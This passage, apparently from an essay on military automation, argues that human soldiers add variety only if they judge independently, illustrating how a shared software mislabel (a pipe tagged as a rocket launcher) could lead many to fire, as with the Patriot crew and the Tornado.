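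Commanders could instead leave soldiers at some of the posts, since a soldier probably differs more from any program than two programs differ from each other. The army would then save fewer soldiers, and the variety of those left at the posts would protect it only if they judged the road for themselves. If the same software labeled the irrigation pipe a rocket launcher on every soldier's screen, many of them might fire at the truck too, just as the Patriot crew trusted the computer's label for the Tornado.
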